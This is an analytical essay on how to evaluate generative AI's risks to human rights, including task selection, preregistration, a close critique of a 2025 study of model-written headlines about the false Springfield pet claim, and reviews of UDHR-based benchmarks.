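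On the trick tests, the middle-sized of Meta's three Llama 2 models was the least biased by all three formulas. Across three realistic tasks and three formulas, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, whereas a model chosen at random would have averaged three. The models are now old and the study covered one kind of bias, so the exact figures matter less than the method. More recently, *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) also found that story-writing and multiple-choice tests of social bias gave inconsistent results.

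Some researchers nevertheless see value in testing a model before anyone has chosen a use. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* lists seven kinds of impact that evaluators can test for at this stage, including bias, privacy and unequal performance across groups. It concedes that such tests give only narrow insights, but argues that they can reveal patterns that are unacceptable in any context. This is a fair limit on the second premise. A model that reveals strangers' medical records unprompted is a problem in almost any product, and one that writes much worse Welsh than English will probably cause trouble wherever Welsh speakers rely on it. Evaluators can use general tests to find such problems and get ideas for tasks, then measure the risk in those tasks.

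### Tasks that are easy to score

An evaluator who chooses the task first may still choose one she already knows how to score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as a question of *content validity*, whether a test covers the whole concept or only a convenient part. For example, a benchmark of how well AI agents use software tools might count only how often their requests to other programs succeed, because a computer can check that. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which works only when there is a fixed correct answer.

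This bias would affect some rights more than others. A registration deadline is easy to check, an omission from a summary is harder to spot, and an effect on how a reader thinks does not appear in the output at all. Evaluators who chose tasks for convenience would therefore often test access to information and hardly ever test freedom of thought. Raman and colleagues warn that their approach could favour what is easy to measure over what matters. They chose headlines for reasons other than convenience, but it surely helped that headlines are short and that much of the sorting could be done by keyword.

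An evaluator who chooses the task first may still test something other than the most serious risk, but the gap is easier to see. If she has ranked news summaries as the most serious risk and then tests spelling, readers of her ranking can ask why. If she had started with a spelling checker, there would be no ranking to compare it with. She can also score difficult tasks by hand. Two experienced editors could learn more about omissions by reading 100 summaries than an evaluator could by running a toxicity score on 100,000.

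Difficulty with scoring can be a good reason to revise a task. Wallach and colleagues expect evaluators to revisit their definitions because of cost and feasibility. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether an AI news digest omits stories that matter to voters might find that her annotators can't agree on which stories matter. She could narrow the definition to stories about candidates on the reader's ballot, which is reasonable if she reports the change and what it leaves out.

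### Results tied to one task

The results of a narrow test may not hold elsewhere. Raman and colleagues call limited generalizability a central challenge for their method because they studied English headlines about one event in American politics. They expect metrics for healthcare, law or education to need substantial changes.

They defend the narrow focus as "by design". The UN criteria are for companies assessing their own practices and products, so the conclusions do not need to apply to other settings as long as the company acts on them responsibly. This defence is convincing for a newspaper deciding whether to use a headline tool. It is less convincing for a developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses, or for a regulator comparing models, because they need to know about many uses and can't test them all.

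A general metric might not help the developer, however. Lum and colleagues found that results from even their realistic tasks largely disagreed, so the model that wrote the least stereotyped bedtime stories was not reliably the least stereotyped in language exercises. A single bias score would have hidden that disagreement. The developer would do better to test several high-risk tasks and report the results separately.

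Evaluators can also test how far a result extends. Reynolds asks them to name the new cases they want to cover and then look for differences that could change the result. For headlines, an evaluator could vary the event, the country and the language one at a time. If the share of uncorrected claims stays about the same across twenty political events but doubles in Spanish, she has good grounds to generalize about English political headlines and a reason to test Spanish separately.

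*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) suggests a more theoretical approach based on a *nomological network*, a set of predictions about how a concept relates to other concepts and to test results. The paper deals with abilities such as reasoning, but an evaluator could try the same approach with risks. She might predict that models which often leave false claims uncorrected in headlines also do so in summaries and phone alerts, and then test that prediction. If it held across many models, a headline test would provide some evidence about the other tasks.

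Reynolds also warns that two sound studies don't necessarily add up to a sound argument. One study might show that a model slants headlines, and another that slanted headlines change readers' opinions. If the readers in the second study saw much stronger slants than the model produces, the two results don't show that this model changes anyone's opinion. In legal research, vendors went beyond the evidence when they cited the design of their AI tools to advertise them as free of hallucinations. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

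### Choosing tasks that a model will pass

A company that selects its own tasks can choose the ones its model does well. Suppose a model passes 14 of 20 candidate tests and the company publishes three. If the company chooses after seeing the results, it can always show three passes, whereas three tests drawn at random would all be passes only about 32% of the time (14/20 × 13/19 × 12/18).

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how the choice of datasets affects which forecasting method looks best. They compared thirteen methods for predicting quantities such as sales or electricity use on thirteen datasets. By choosing just four of the datasets, a researcher could make 46% of the methods look like the best and 77% look like one of the top three. Increasing the number of datasets from three to six cut the risk of naming the wrong winner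 by about 40%. Forecasting is very different from human rights, but the choice of tasks can skew an evaluation in the same way, and using only one or two tasks leaves even more room for this.

There is less evidence that AI developers do this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on nine benchmarks that developers were thought to optimise for and ten that they were not. It found no statistically significant sign of developers optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores strategically, but with so few benchmarks it could have missed a moderate effect. It also looked at capabilities, and a company may have more reason to hide harm to people's rights than a low capability score.

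Outsiders often can't check published results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 of them and found that, for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. Raman and colleagues also worry that organisations could adopt their framework for public relations or to satisfy a regulator without changing anything important.

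### Recording and fixing the selection

A simple safeguard is for evaluators to publish the tasks they considered and rejected, with reasons. They have good reason to drop cricket reports, for example, if a serious effect is implausible. Having no way to score a task is a reason to postpone it, and evaluators should record that the risk remains unknown. Readers can then see whether the rejected tasks follow a suspicious pattern, such as all involving criticism of the government that paid for the evaluation.

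The evaluator should also fix the selection before she sees the results, which researchers call *preregistration*. Reuel and colleagues include it in their framework for reporting evaluations. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an especially strict version, designed to stop researchers from trying different settings until they get the result they want. The researchers ran a pilot on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their datasets, settings, exclusion rules and a rule for which future models would count, then tested six models released after that date. They could not have adjusted the test to suit those models, because nobody outside the companies had access to them at the time of registration.

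An evaluator who pilots five tasks and picks the one with the most failures will tend to overestimate its failure rate if she relies on the pilot data, because the worst result in a small sample is often partly bad luck. She can avoid this by using the pilot only to choose the task, registering the choice, and then estimating the rate from new outputs.

Registering what the results would mean also helps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusions. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered these interpretations in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. A newspaper could similarly commit to withdrawing its voting chatbot if more than one answer in a thousand gives a wrong deadline. Without this commitment, it might see a rate of one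 in two hundred and decide that this is acceptable.

Preregistration can't stop a company from choosing an easy task. A developer that already knows its model writes good headlines can still preregister a headline test. The ranking by severity and the list of rejected tasks are better protection against this, particularly if people outside the company help to draw them up. If every detail is published in advance, however, developers could train their models on the test. An evaluator can avoid most of this risk by publishing the chosen tasks and the reasons for them, while leaving the test articles with a third party until the testing is finished.

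## A worked case: headlines about a false political claim

In 2025, Raman and colleagues applied every stage of their method to headline writing, from choosing the task to judging how far it threatened two rights. Newer models have since replaced the five they tested. Popken and Raman gave no results for later models when they recommended the study again in September 2026, so its percentages describe what models did in 2025. The design is still useful because an evaluator can trace most of the findings to a choice of article, prompt or metric.

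### The claim about Springfield

In a televised debate with Kamala Harris on 10 September 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The claim was false, and the moderators said so on air, but it spread quickly.

Raman and colleagues chose political journalism because it influences voters, and headlines because people often read nothing else. Newsrooms also have a practical reason to want machine-written headlines, since many already test several on readers to see which gets the most clicks, and a model can write the alternatives in seconds.

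The Springfield claim was a good way to test this task. A model could repeat the claim, correct it or leave it out, and a single headline would show which it had done. Outlets with different politics had covered the story, so the researchers could see whether a model copied an outlet's slant. The claim also targeted an ethnic minority, so a bad headline could harm the people it described as well as its readers.

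### Fourteen articles and twelve prompts

The researchers searched Google for "haitians trump springfield pets" and kept English-language news reports from 10 to 12 September, leaving out fact-checks and opinion pieces. They took one article from each of 14 outlets: six national American outlets, four international ones, three local papers in Ohio, and *The Haitian Times*, which serves the Haitian diaspora.

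Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, put six of the outlets in the study left of centre, three in the middle, three right of centre and one, Fox, on the right. It had no rating for *The Haitian Times*. No outlet was rated "left", so the sample is lopsided, and any finding about strongly right-wing coverage depends on a single Fox article about a focus group.

By the time these articles appeared, the moderators had already corrected Trump, and most of the published headlines called the claim false or reported a denial. The models could usually find the correction in the text they were given, so the test mainly measures whether they include it in the headline. An evaluator learns much less from it about how models handle a rumour in its first hour, before anyone has checked it, when a misleading headline might do the most damage.

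Five models, 14 articles and 12 prompts make 840 combinations, or 168 for each model. The researchers must have generated several headlines for each combination, because they report a rate of about one in 1,200 for GPT-4o. But more headlines about the same 14 articles add little information about how the models would handle other articles.

The prompts probably made the models look better than they are. Eight of the twelve specified a headline that was "clear, unbiased" or "factual, informative", and none specified one that would attract clicks, although newsrooms want alternative headlines partly for that purpose. The published results pool all the prompts. Comparing the four plainly worded prompts with the other eight would have shown how much the request for neutrality affected the results.

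### Labelling by hand and by keyword

Two researchers labelled 120 generated headlines and the 14 published ones. For each headline, they answered 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it named an ethnic group or called Trump's statement false, and placed it on a five-point scale from left to right.

They measured their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

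κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of headlines on which they agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two people agree on 90% of headlines and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. The average over the yes-or-no questions was 0.802, which is strong agreement. However, the two annotators had designed the study together, so strangers might not have agreed as well, and a Haitian reader might have drawn some of the lines elsewhere.

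The researchers used keywords to label the remaining headlines, and these labels matched the hand labels 78.6% of the time. Of the headlines that the keywords marked as having some feature, the annotators had also marked 77.4% (*precision*). Of the headlines that the annotators had marked, the keywords found 81.3% (*recall*). Most of the false alarms and misses cancel out. Recall divided by precision is 1.05, so on average the keywords overcount a feature by about 5%. The overall totals are therefore probably decent estimates, but a gap of one or two percentage points between models is much less trustworthy, since one model may use more of the phrases that the keywords miss.

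### Correcting the claim

To assess access to information, Raman and colleagues sorted headlines by whether and how they corrected the claim. "Trump falsely claims immigrants are eating pets" is an *explicit correction*, and "Ohio Leaders Deny Claims of Haitian Migrants Eating Pets" is an *implicit correction*. A headline with *no correction* mentions or implies the claim without disputing it. The type of headline represents the scale of the harm, and the share of headlines of each type represents its likelihood.

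The headline "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets" is literally true, because he did renew it, but it does not correct the claim. The researchers take their standard from journalism, and they read the Society of Professional Journalists' code as requiring active correction. That standard is fair for a newsroom, but as a legal requirement it would face the doubts about whether anyone has a right to accurate information.

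Across all five models, 53.3% of headlines corrected the claim explicitly, 28.2% corrected it implicitly and 18.5% did not correct it. To measure scope, the researchers also counted how many of the uncorrected headlines named Haitians. The last column below is the product of the two columns before it.

| Model | Explicit | Implicit | None | Uncorrected headlines that name Haitians | Uncorrected and naming Haitians, as a share of all headlines |
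|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 51.9% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% | 71.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 69.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 62.9% | 14.7% |

The researchers describe Claude as the strongest model and Llama as the weakest. Claude explicitly corrected the claim most often, but GPT-4o left slightly fewer headlines uncorrected, and Gemini had the lowest rate of explicit correction. On these figures, a newsroom that mainly wants to avoid uncorrected headlines has no reason to prefer Claude to GPT-4o. The 11-point gap between Claude and Llama is probably too large for labelling errors alone to explain.

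### Naming Haitians

Claude also had the highest share of uncorrected headlines that named Haitians. Raman and colleagues conclude that when Claude failed to correct the claim, it often emphasised the targeted group. They treat this as a trade-off: better correction came with a wider scope of harm.

Despite the 72.8% figure, the last column of the table shows that Claude was less likely than any other model except GPT-4o to produce an uncorrected headline about Haitians, because it produced so few uncorrected headlines overall. An editor who chose Llama over Claude because of that figure would have published more of these headlines.

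Claude's uncorrected headlines weren't unusually focused on Haitians either. Only two of the 14 published headlines (about 14%) contain the word "Haitians". The study reports that the models raised this share by 58 to 69 percentage points, which implies that they named Haitians in 72% to 83% of all their headlines. Every model named Haitians less often in headlines that failed to correct the claim than in its headlines overall. For Claude, the share was 73% in the uncorrected headlines and roughly 83% overall.

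The more striking result is that all five models named Haitians far more often than the newsrooms did. It is hard to say whether this is harmful. Raman and colleagues worry that emphasising the group could reinforce harmful associations, but also that leaving it out could hide the racist nature of the claim. Both worries are reasonable, but together they mean that any change from the published headline counts as a risk. The search terms included "haitians", so the articles very likely named the group, and a generated headline that names the people falsely accused may just be more specific than one about "migrants".

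### A headline that does not state the claim

One of the study's examples of "no correction" is the headline "Findlay Mayor Says City Managing Growing Haitian Population Amid Springfield Controversy". It does not mention pets, so a reader who had never heard the rumour would not learn it from the headline. The *Toledo Blade* article was about how another Ohio city was welcoming immigrants, and a headline about the mayor seems a fair description of it.

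The Findlay article is one of 14, so it supplies about 7% of the headlines. If every headline the models wrote for it resembled this one, they would account for 7 of the 18.5 percentage points of uncorrected headlines, and for more than half of GPT-4o's 12.8%. The true contribution is probably smaller, since some of the headlines may have mentioned the claim, but the overall rate mixes two quite different kinds of headline.

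A fourth category, for headlines that don't mention the claim, would have separated them. It would also have filled a gap in the design. The researchers name three ways a headline can damage access to information: repeating the claim without saying it is false, leaving out or playing down the incident, and denying the claim without evidence. They don't measure the second, and headlines that do the third get the best score on their metric, since "falsely claims" is a denial without evidence. Few headlines have room for evidence, so the stated standard may be too high for this task, and a summary would be a better place to test it.

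### How the newsrooms did

The researchers compare generated headlines with published ones on slant and mentions of identity, but not on whether they correct the claim. The 14 published headlines are short enough to sort by hand. Six call the claim false, including those from Reuters, the Associated Press and *The New York Times*. Four discredit it in other ways, such as reporting that Ohio's governor dismissed it. The other four, from Fox, Russia Today, the *Columbus Dispatch* and the *Toledo Blade*, contain no correction, although the last two do not state the claim either.

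| | Explicit | Implicit | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 published headlines | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| Generated headlines, all models | 53% | 28% | 18.5% |

On this rough count, the models corrected the claim somewhat more often than the newsrooms had. Changing one label would move a newsroom figure by seven points, so we can safely conclude only that the study gives no sign that the models were worse. A newspaper deciding whether to let a model write its headlines needs to compare the model's headlines with those they would replace, and 18.5% sounds more alarming without that comparison.

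### A left-right scale made from text

To assess effects on freedom of thought, Raman and colleagues measured whether a generated headline was more partisan than the published one, or partisan in the opposite direction. They built a method in several steps to place thousands of headlines on a scale from left to right.

They first turned the annotators' answers into a list of ones and zeros for each headline, with 14 entries for features such as calling Trump's statement racist. They found the list most strongly associated with left-leaning coverage and made it the left end of the scale. For the right end, they took the list that differed from it most. (They used *Manhattan distance*, which for ones and zeros is the number of entries that differ.)

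They then converted each headline into 768 numbers using an *embedding model*, software that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They trained a small neural network to predict those numbers from a headline's 14 features. When they gave the network the two extreme lists, it produced two points, *L* and *R*, where a far-left and a far-right headline should lie.

A headline's score is its position along the line between those points. In one standard form, for a headline with embedding *h*, this is

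*s* = (*h* − *L*) · (*R* − *L*) / |*R* − *L*|²,

which equals 0 at the left end and 1 at the right. The researchers compared the score of each generated headline with that of the published one. *Amplification* means that the model pushed the headline further in the direction it already leaned, and a *flip* means that it reversed the lean. They counted everything else as preservation.

The scores matched the annotators' left-right ratings fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.759, where 1 means identical order. The paper gives the same figure for the agreement between the two annotators, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

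The scale is weakest at its right end, which the researchers defined as the opposite of the left end rather than deriving it from right-leaning headlines. If the headlines that annotators rated as left-leaning tended to call Trump's statement false, racist or rambling, the right end represents headlines that do none of these. A routine headline about a council meeting would lie towards the right, and a headline would move to the left if it corrected a false claim.

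The study's examples suggest that this happened. Reuters, which Media Bias Fact Check rates as neutral, wrote "At debate, Trump shares falsehoods about pet-eating, infanticide". A model's version began "Trump Makes False Claims, Spreads Viral Misinformation" and added that the moderators had checked his statements. The study lists this as amplification, but it is an excellent correction. In the example of a flip, the original is a *Columbus Dispatch* headline that few readers would call partisan, "Springfield Haitians, other residents respond to being at center of immigration debate". The model's version, "Trump's Unsubstantiated Claims About Haitian Immigrants Spark Controversy in Springfield", discredits a claim that the original left out.

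In both cases the model's output scored well on the first metric but counted as a risk to freedom of thought on the second. An evaluator could avoid this by comparing slant only between headlines of the same correction type, or by building the right end of the scale from headlines that people had rated as right-leaning. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether a model's output is politically biased or states a fact that one side dislikes.

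### Rare shifts in slant

Significant amplification occurred in 3.0% of cases and significant flips in 0.2%. Gemini amplified most often (5.8%), followed by Llama (3.5%), GPT-4o (3.0%), DeepSeek (2.0%) and Claude (0.5%). Claude had the most flips, at 0.8%, and DeepSeek had none.

"Significant" here means statistically significant, but the paper does not name the test or the threshold. At the conventional 5% threshold, a test would flag about 5% of headlines by chance even if their slant had not changed, which is more than the 3.2% that the study found. The differences between models may well be real, since chance alone would not produce a twelvefold difference between Gemini and Claude. But the overall rate is weak evidence that the models changed the slant of these stories.

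The slant scores of the generated and published headlines were closely correlated (0.758), so the models mostly reproduced whatever slant they were given. The metric counts this as safe, so a model that wrote a faithful headline for the Russia Today article, "Trump's running mate claims immigrants eat cats", would pass, even though Media Bias Fact Check rates that outlet's factual accuracy as very low. A more neutral headline for the same article could count as a flip. Raman and colleagues accept that a departure from the original can be an improvement, but they have no category for such improvements.

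The researchers also used embeddings to measure how closely headlines matched their articles, how far they changed the emphasis and how much they varied between prompts. These scores are hard to interpret as measures of risk. GPT-4o's headlines varied the most and DeepSeek's the least. The researchers say that high variety may be a sign of instability and low variety a sign of ideological uniformity, but they count GPT-4o's variety in its favour when they compare the models. All the models' headlines matched the articles about equally closely, with scores from 0.716 to 0.741. A newsroom could reasonably ignore these measures when choosing a model.

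### From low rates to a "high" likelihood

The last stage of the method turns the numbers into ratings of risk. For headline writing across all five models, the researchers reached these:

| | Access to information | Freedom of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Medium | High |
| Scope | High | Medium |
| Remediability | Limited | Limited |
| Likelihood | Medium | High |

The likelihood ratings are puzzling. The models left the claim uncorrected in 18.5% of headlines, and the paper rated the likelihood for access to information as medium. They shifted the slant in only 3.2%, yet the paper rated the likelihood for freedom of thought as high. It defines no thresholds for these ratings and gives no separate reason for the second.

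The task is the same for both rights, so how often people do it cannot explain why one rating is higher. Surveys also don't show that most journalists did this task constantly at the time. Only 4% of the UK journalists in Thurman's survey used AI daily to write parts of articles such as headlines, although a few people on a homepage desk can write many headlines.

Mentions of identity are the most plausible explanation for the high likelihood rating. All the models named Haitians much more often than the newsrooms did, and the researchers say that these shifts can affect how readers understand the causes of an event. If every extra mention counts as a possible effect on opinion, the likelihood is high. But the researchers introduced mentions of identity as a measure of scope and cite them again when they rate scope as medium, so the same evidence would support two ratings. Nobody had tested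 whether seeing the word "Haitian" in a headline that calls the claim false changes what a reader thinks of Haitians.

The high rating for scale has a similar weakness. Raman and colleagues base it on how central freedom of thought is to independent thinking (though they mistakenly name access to information in that sentence). That is a reason to take the right seriously, but it would justify the same rating for every task that involves freedom of thought, including trivial ones.

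The figures would better support two separate statements. A partisan shift was unlikely in any one headline, though at a rate of 3%, a site that publishes 2,000 headlines a month would still have about 60 with such a shift. Extra mentions of Haitians were very likely, but their effect on opinion is unknown. The researchers' summary is closer to these statements than their ratings are, since it describes severe harms as rare and milder problems, such as subtle framing, as consistent.

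### The missing half of freedom of expression

The case study opens by linking political news to freedom of expression and freedom of thought, then analyses access to information and freedom of thought. Access to information is part of freedom of expression, so the analysis still covers part of that right. It covers the people who receive information but leaves out the journalists, outlets and quoted people who impart it.

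In the published Columbus headline, Haitian residents are the subject of the sentence and they respond, while in the model's version the subject is Trump's claims about them. The study recorded the change in slant, but not that the residents had lost their place as speakers in a story about them. An evaluator could measure this loss in the same headlines by counting how often each version presents Haitians as saying or doing something.

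She could also look at the effect on an outlet's own voice. *The Guardian* wrote that Trump "rambles falsely", and *The Haitian Times* called his claims racist. Both were editorial choices about how to describe a politician. If a model replaced them with much the same cautious wording, no reader would be misinformed, but the outlets would find it harder to sound different from one another. The objection that editors can reject the model's draft is fairly strong here, because they know their paper's style and would notice its absence more easily than a slight change in slant.

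### Newer evidence about slant

More recent studies suggest that the most common change is a weakened slant, which the 2025 headline study's categories would miss. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features of three web browsers. Of the articles with an ideological bias, 30.8% got a more neutral summary, averaged over the browsers. Only 2.6% of neutral articles got a biased one. The headline study has categories for strengthening or reversing a slant but none for weakening it, so a headline that lost half its slant would presumably have counted as preservation.

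Weakening can be harmful, and it can affect one side more than the other. The browsers toned down 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans and 22.6% of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues think this may reflect differences in how the original articles expressed their views rather than a bias in the software. Either way, an evaluator who measured only amplification and flips would have had no reason to look for this difference.

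Their accuracy measure has the opposite weakness. It counts a sentence as accurate if the source article supports it, so a summary that faithfully repeated a false claim from an article would pass. In an average summary, 82.8% of the sentences passed. The browser study covers far more articles and topics than the headline study, so it is much stronger evidence about slant, but it can't replace the count of uncorrected claims.

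*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) also found a drift to the centre. Nine models summarised 1,000 articles, and another model, Gemini 3 Pro, labelled each summary as left, centre or right. When the prompt asked for a faithful summary, only about 40% of the summaries had the same label as the original article, and most of the others moved to the centre. Gemini's labelling may account for part of this drift, because its labels for whole articles agreed only weakly with the reference labels (a kappa of 0.205), and it tended to answer "centre".

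Prompt wording made a large difference in that experiment, which is another reason to doubt results that pool twelve mostly neutral requests. When the prompt asked for a slant, the judge recognised it in 95% of Grok 4's left-leaning summaries and 83% of its right-leaning ones, the highest rates of any model. The headline study dropped an earlier Grok, but any repeat should include the current version, since this model family is the most likely to produce slanted text on request.

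A repeat would also need to update its account of who writes headlines. In January 2026, Google officially adopted AI-written headlines in Discover, the personalised feed in its smartphone app, according to *Columbia Journalism Review*'s "The identity crisis coming for news SEO". One read "US reverses foreign drone ban", above a *PCMag* article that reported the opposite. Readers might therefore see Google's headline even if an editor had written an accurate one. Google has also tried rewriting headlines in search results, though it says it has no plans to make that a regular feature.

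## Starting from the text of the Declaration instead of from a use

The headline study started from a use of a model, but the UN human rights office and several research teams started from a list of rights and wrote risk examples or test questions for each one.

### The UN's list of risks

The UN human rights office's taxonomy of generative AI risks has ten entries: physical and psychological harm; equality and discrimination; property; privacy; thought, religion, conscience and opinion; expression and access to information; public affairs; work; the rights of the child; and culture, art and science. Each gives examples of what could go wrong. The main concern for thought and opinion is generated content that manipulates what people believe, and for expression and information it is false content that people take for fact.

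An evaluator can't test "false content that people take for fact" until she knows who is reading it and why. Suppose a city offers tenants a chatbot for housing questions. Some tenants who have just received an eviction notice ask how many days they have to contest it, and a wrong answer could make them miss their chance at a hearing. The task is then "answering tenants' questions about deadlines for contesting an eviction", and the false content that matters is a wrong number of days. The evaluator took the right and the general worry from the taxonomy, but she got the rest by looking at a use. Another evaluator could start from the same entry and end up testing captions for war photographs.

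In *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview published by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), a UN human rights official likewise says that the implications of generative AI depend on the type of tool, the sector and the wider context, such as how strong the rule of law is in a country.

The taxonomy works better as a checklist for someone who already has a use in mind. The entry on equality, for example, might have led the Berkeley researchers to analyse discrimination separately.

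### Four things a test can measure

Researchers who build a benchmark from the Declaration have to turn each article into something a model can respond to. They can do this in several ways, which measure different things. The examples below all concern freedom of expression during riots in a capital city.

| What the test measures | Example |
|---|---|
| Endorsing a right | Does the model agree that members of an ethnic minority have freedom of expression? |
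| Accepting limits on it | Does the model approve when the government blocks news sites until the riots end? |
| Reasoning about it | Can the model find the relevant treaty paragraph and work out whether the block meets its conditions? |
| Affecting someone's enjoyment of it | Does a moderation model delete a witness's account of the riots, and can she publish it elsewhere? |

A model could agree that everyone has freedom of expression and still delete the witness's post. Only the last question in the table is about an adverse impact in the UN's sense. Nearly all the benchmarks that start from a list of rights address one of the other three questions.

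### Asking whether people have a right

The most direct way to test whether a model endorses a right is to ask it. In *Do LLMs exhibit demographic parity in responses to queries about Human Rights?*, Javed, Kay and colleagues (2025) asked three models 15 questions about each of 17 national and ethnic groups, including whether the group should have the right to a fair and public hearing. They counted an answer as *hedging* if it brought up an opposing view, and as *non-affirmation* if it never clearly said yes. Hedging ranged from 8% of answers for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 19% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and non-affirmation from 2% to 9% across the three models.

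All three models hedged more about some groups than others, and these were largely the same groups, with correlations between models of 0.70 to 0.85. The pattern held when the researchers asked whether a group should be *denied* a right. The gap between groups grew sharply for the right to a nationality and the right to return to one's country. Javed and colleagues suspect that the models learned from similar data, in which writers often equivocate about groups involved in conflicts.

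One of the 15 questions concerns freedom of religion, which Article 18 protects. None concerns thought, opinion or expression, so a model could get a perfect score without answering a question about Article 19.

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) had five models fill in the World Values Survey, which was not written to test models. Researchers use this long questionnaire to compare attitudes across countries. Three models then voted on whether each answer violated any article of the UDHR. By this count, the share of answers judged violations ranged from 11.9% for GPT-4 to 15.6% for BLOOM, a model trained on 46 languages.

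For Articles 18 to 20, which cover thought, expression and assembly, the figure was 1.1% to 1.4%. One of the flagged answers was Llama-3's agreement that "the only acceptable religion is my religion". Most of the survey has nothing to do with these freedoms, so the low figure is not evidence that the models respect them. The published percentages differ by multiples of about 0.28 points, which suggests that each model gave roughly 350 answers. If so, the best and worst models on Articles 18 to 20 differed by one answer.

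Zhou and colleagues conclude that models whose answers were less typical of rich Western democracies violated rights more often. The evidence for this is weak. BLOOM fits the pattern, but Qwen, a Chinese model whose answers were much less Western than GPT-3.5's, had an overall violation rate of 14.0%, against 13.9% for GPT-3.5.

### Asking whether a limit is acceptable

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. There were six for each of 24 articles of the Declaration, covering minor and severe restrictions in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. Machine translation into seven more languages brought the total to 1,152. Eleven models judged whether each action was acceptable, once by choosing a number from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) and once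 by writing a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 then scored on the same scale.

Every model accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. The models accepted limits most readily on property, movement and education, and least readily on freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition before the law. Articles 18 and 19 are in neither group. The models also accepted limits more readily in emergencies, especially natural disasters.

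Most models accepted more restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Part of the difference may come from the translations. One English scenario describes a hurricane that leaves much of the country "without power". The Chinese version uses a word for political power, not electricity, so it seems to describe a collapse of authority, which might make emergency measures look more reasonable. The researchers checked their translations by translating them back into English, but this would probably miss the error because the Chinese word also translates back as "power".

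A bigger difficulty is that no single score is correct for every right. If a government punishes people for private opinions, any score above 1 is legally wrong, because freedom of opinion allows no limits. But a 4 (approval with conditions) could be correct for a restriction on expression that passes the three-part test. The study calls Article 18 "Freedom of Religion or Belief", so its scenarios may well concern worship, which a state can also limit. A low average score therefore shows that a model is reluctant to restrict rights, but not that its answers are legally correct.

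People disagree about these scenarios too. Four graduate students rated 20 of them, and pairs of students gave the same rating only 21% of the time. One student's average rating was 2.10 and another's was 3.60, a wider gap than many of the gaps between models.

### A question for every article

In UDHRBench, Raad and colleagues combined questions about whether models endorse rights with questions about whether they accept limits on them. Half of the 1,124 questions require a yes or no with a short explanation. The rest use stories, moral dilemmas and built-in assumptions to elicit views that a model might not otherwise express. The researchers collected answers from four chatbots between November 2025 and February 2026. The table shows how many answers they labelled as misaligned with the Declaration.

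| Chatbot | All questions | Article 18 (14 questions) | Article 19 (15 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 11.2% | 0 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 42.1% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 4 | 6 |
| Fanar 2 | 10.2% | 4 | 0 |

Fanar, which comes from the Qatari university where most of the researchers work, has the lowest overall rate, partly because 12.5% of its responses were refused, blocked or otherwise impossible to judge. Leaving those out raises its rate to 11.7%, slightly above ChatGPT's.

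The benchmark covers every article, but very unevenly. Article 2, on discrimination, has 153 questions, while Articles 18 and 19 together have 29, or 2.6% of the total. We can therefore learn very little about thought or expression from a chatbot's overall score. The separate figures for those two articles are also imprecise. If the 15 questions on Article 19 were a random sample of all possible questions about it, Grok's 7 misaligned answers would be consistent with a true misalignment rate between about 25% and 70%.

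Raad and colleagues describe their questions as a stress test and warn that the rates do not apply to ordinary use. When the chatbots went wrong, they rarely rejected a right openly. Instead, they justified restrictions in terms of efficiency, risk or science, so a toxicity filter would probably miss these answers.

### Disputed labels

The benchmark's scores are only as reliable as the annotators' labels, and some of those labels are hard to defend. On the question about police patrols, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini answered yes to using crime statistics, and the annotators labelled all three answers misaligned with Article 2. They reasoned that heavier patrols lead to more arrests, which then appear to confirm the statistics, so past discrimination can keep a neighbourhood under suspicion.

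That concern is serious, particularly if the statistics count arrests, but it is weaker if they count burglaries that residents reported. Those residents also have a right to security, and many may want more patrols. Article 2 bans discrimination on grounds such as race and religion, but whether a patrol plan discriminates depends on the data and on how officers behave, neither of which is in the question. ChatGPT addressed part of this by saying that more patrols should bring more protection, not more harassment. Fanar also said yes but added that police must avoid racial profiling, and the annotators labelled its answer partially aligned. The choice of label seems to depend largely on whether the chatbot mentioned race.

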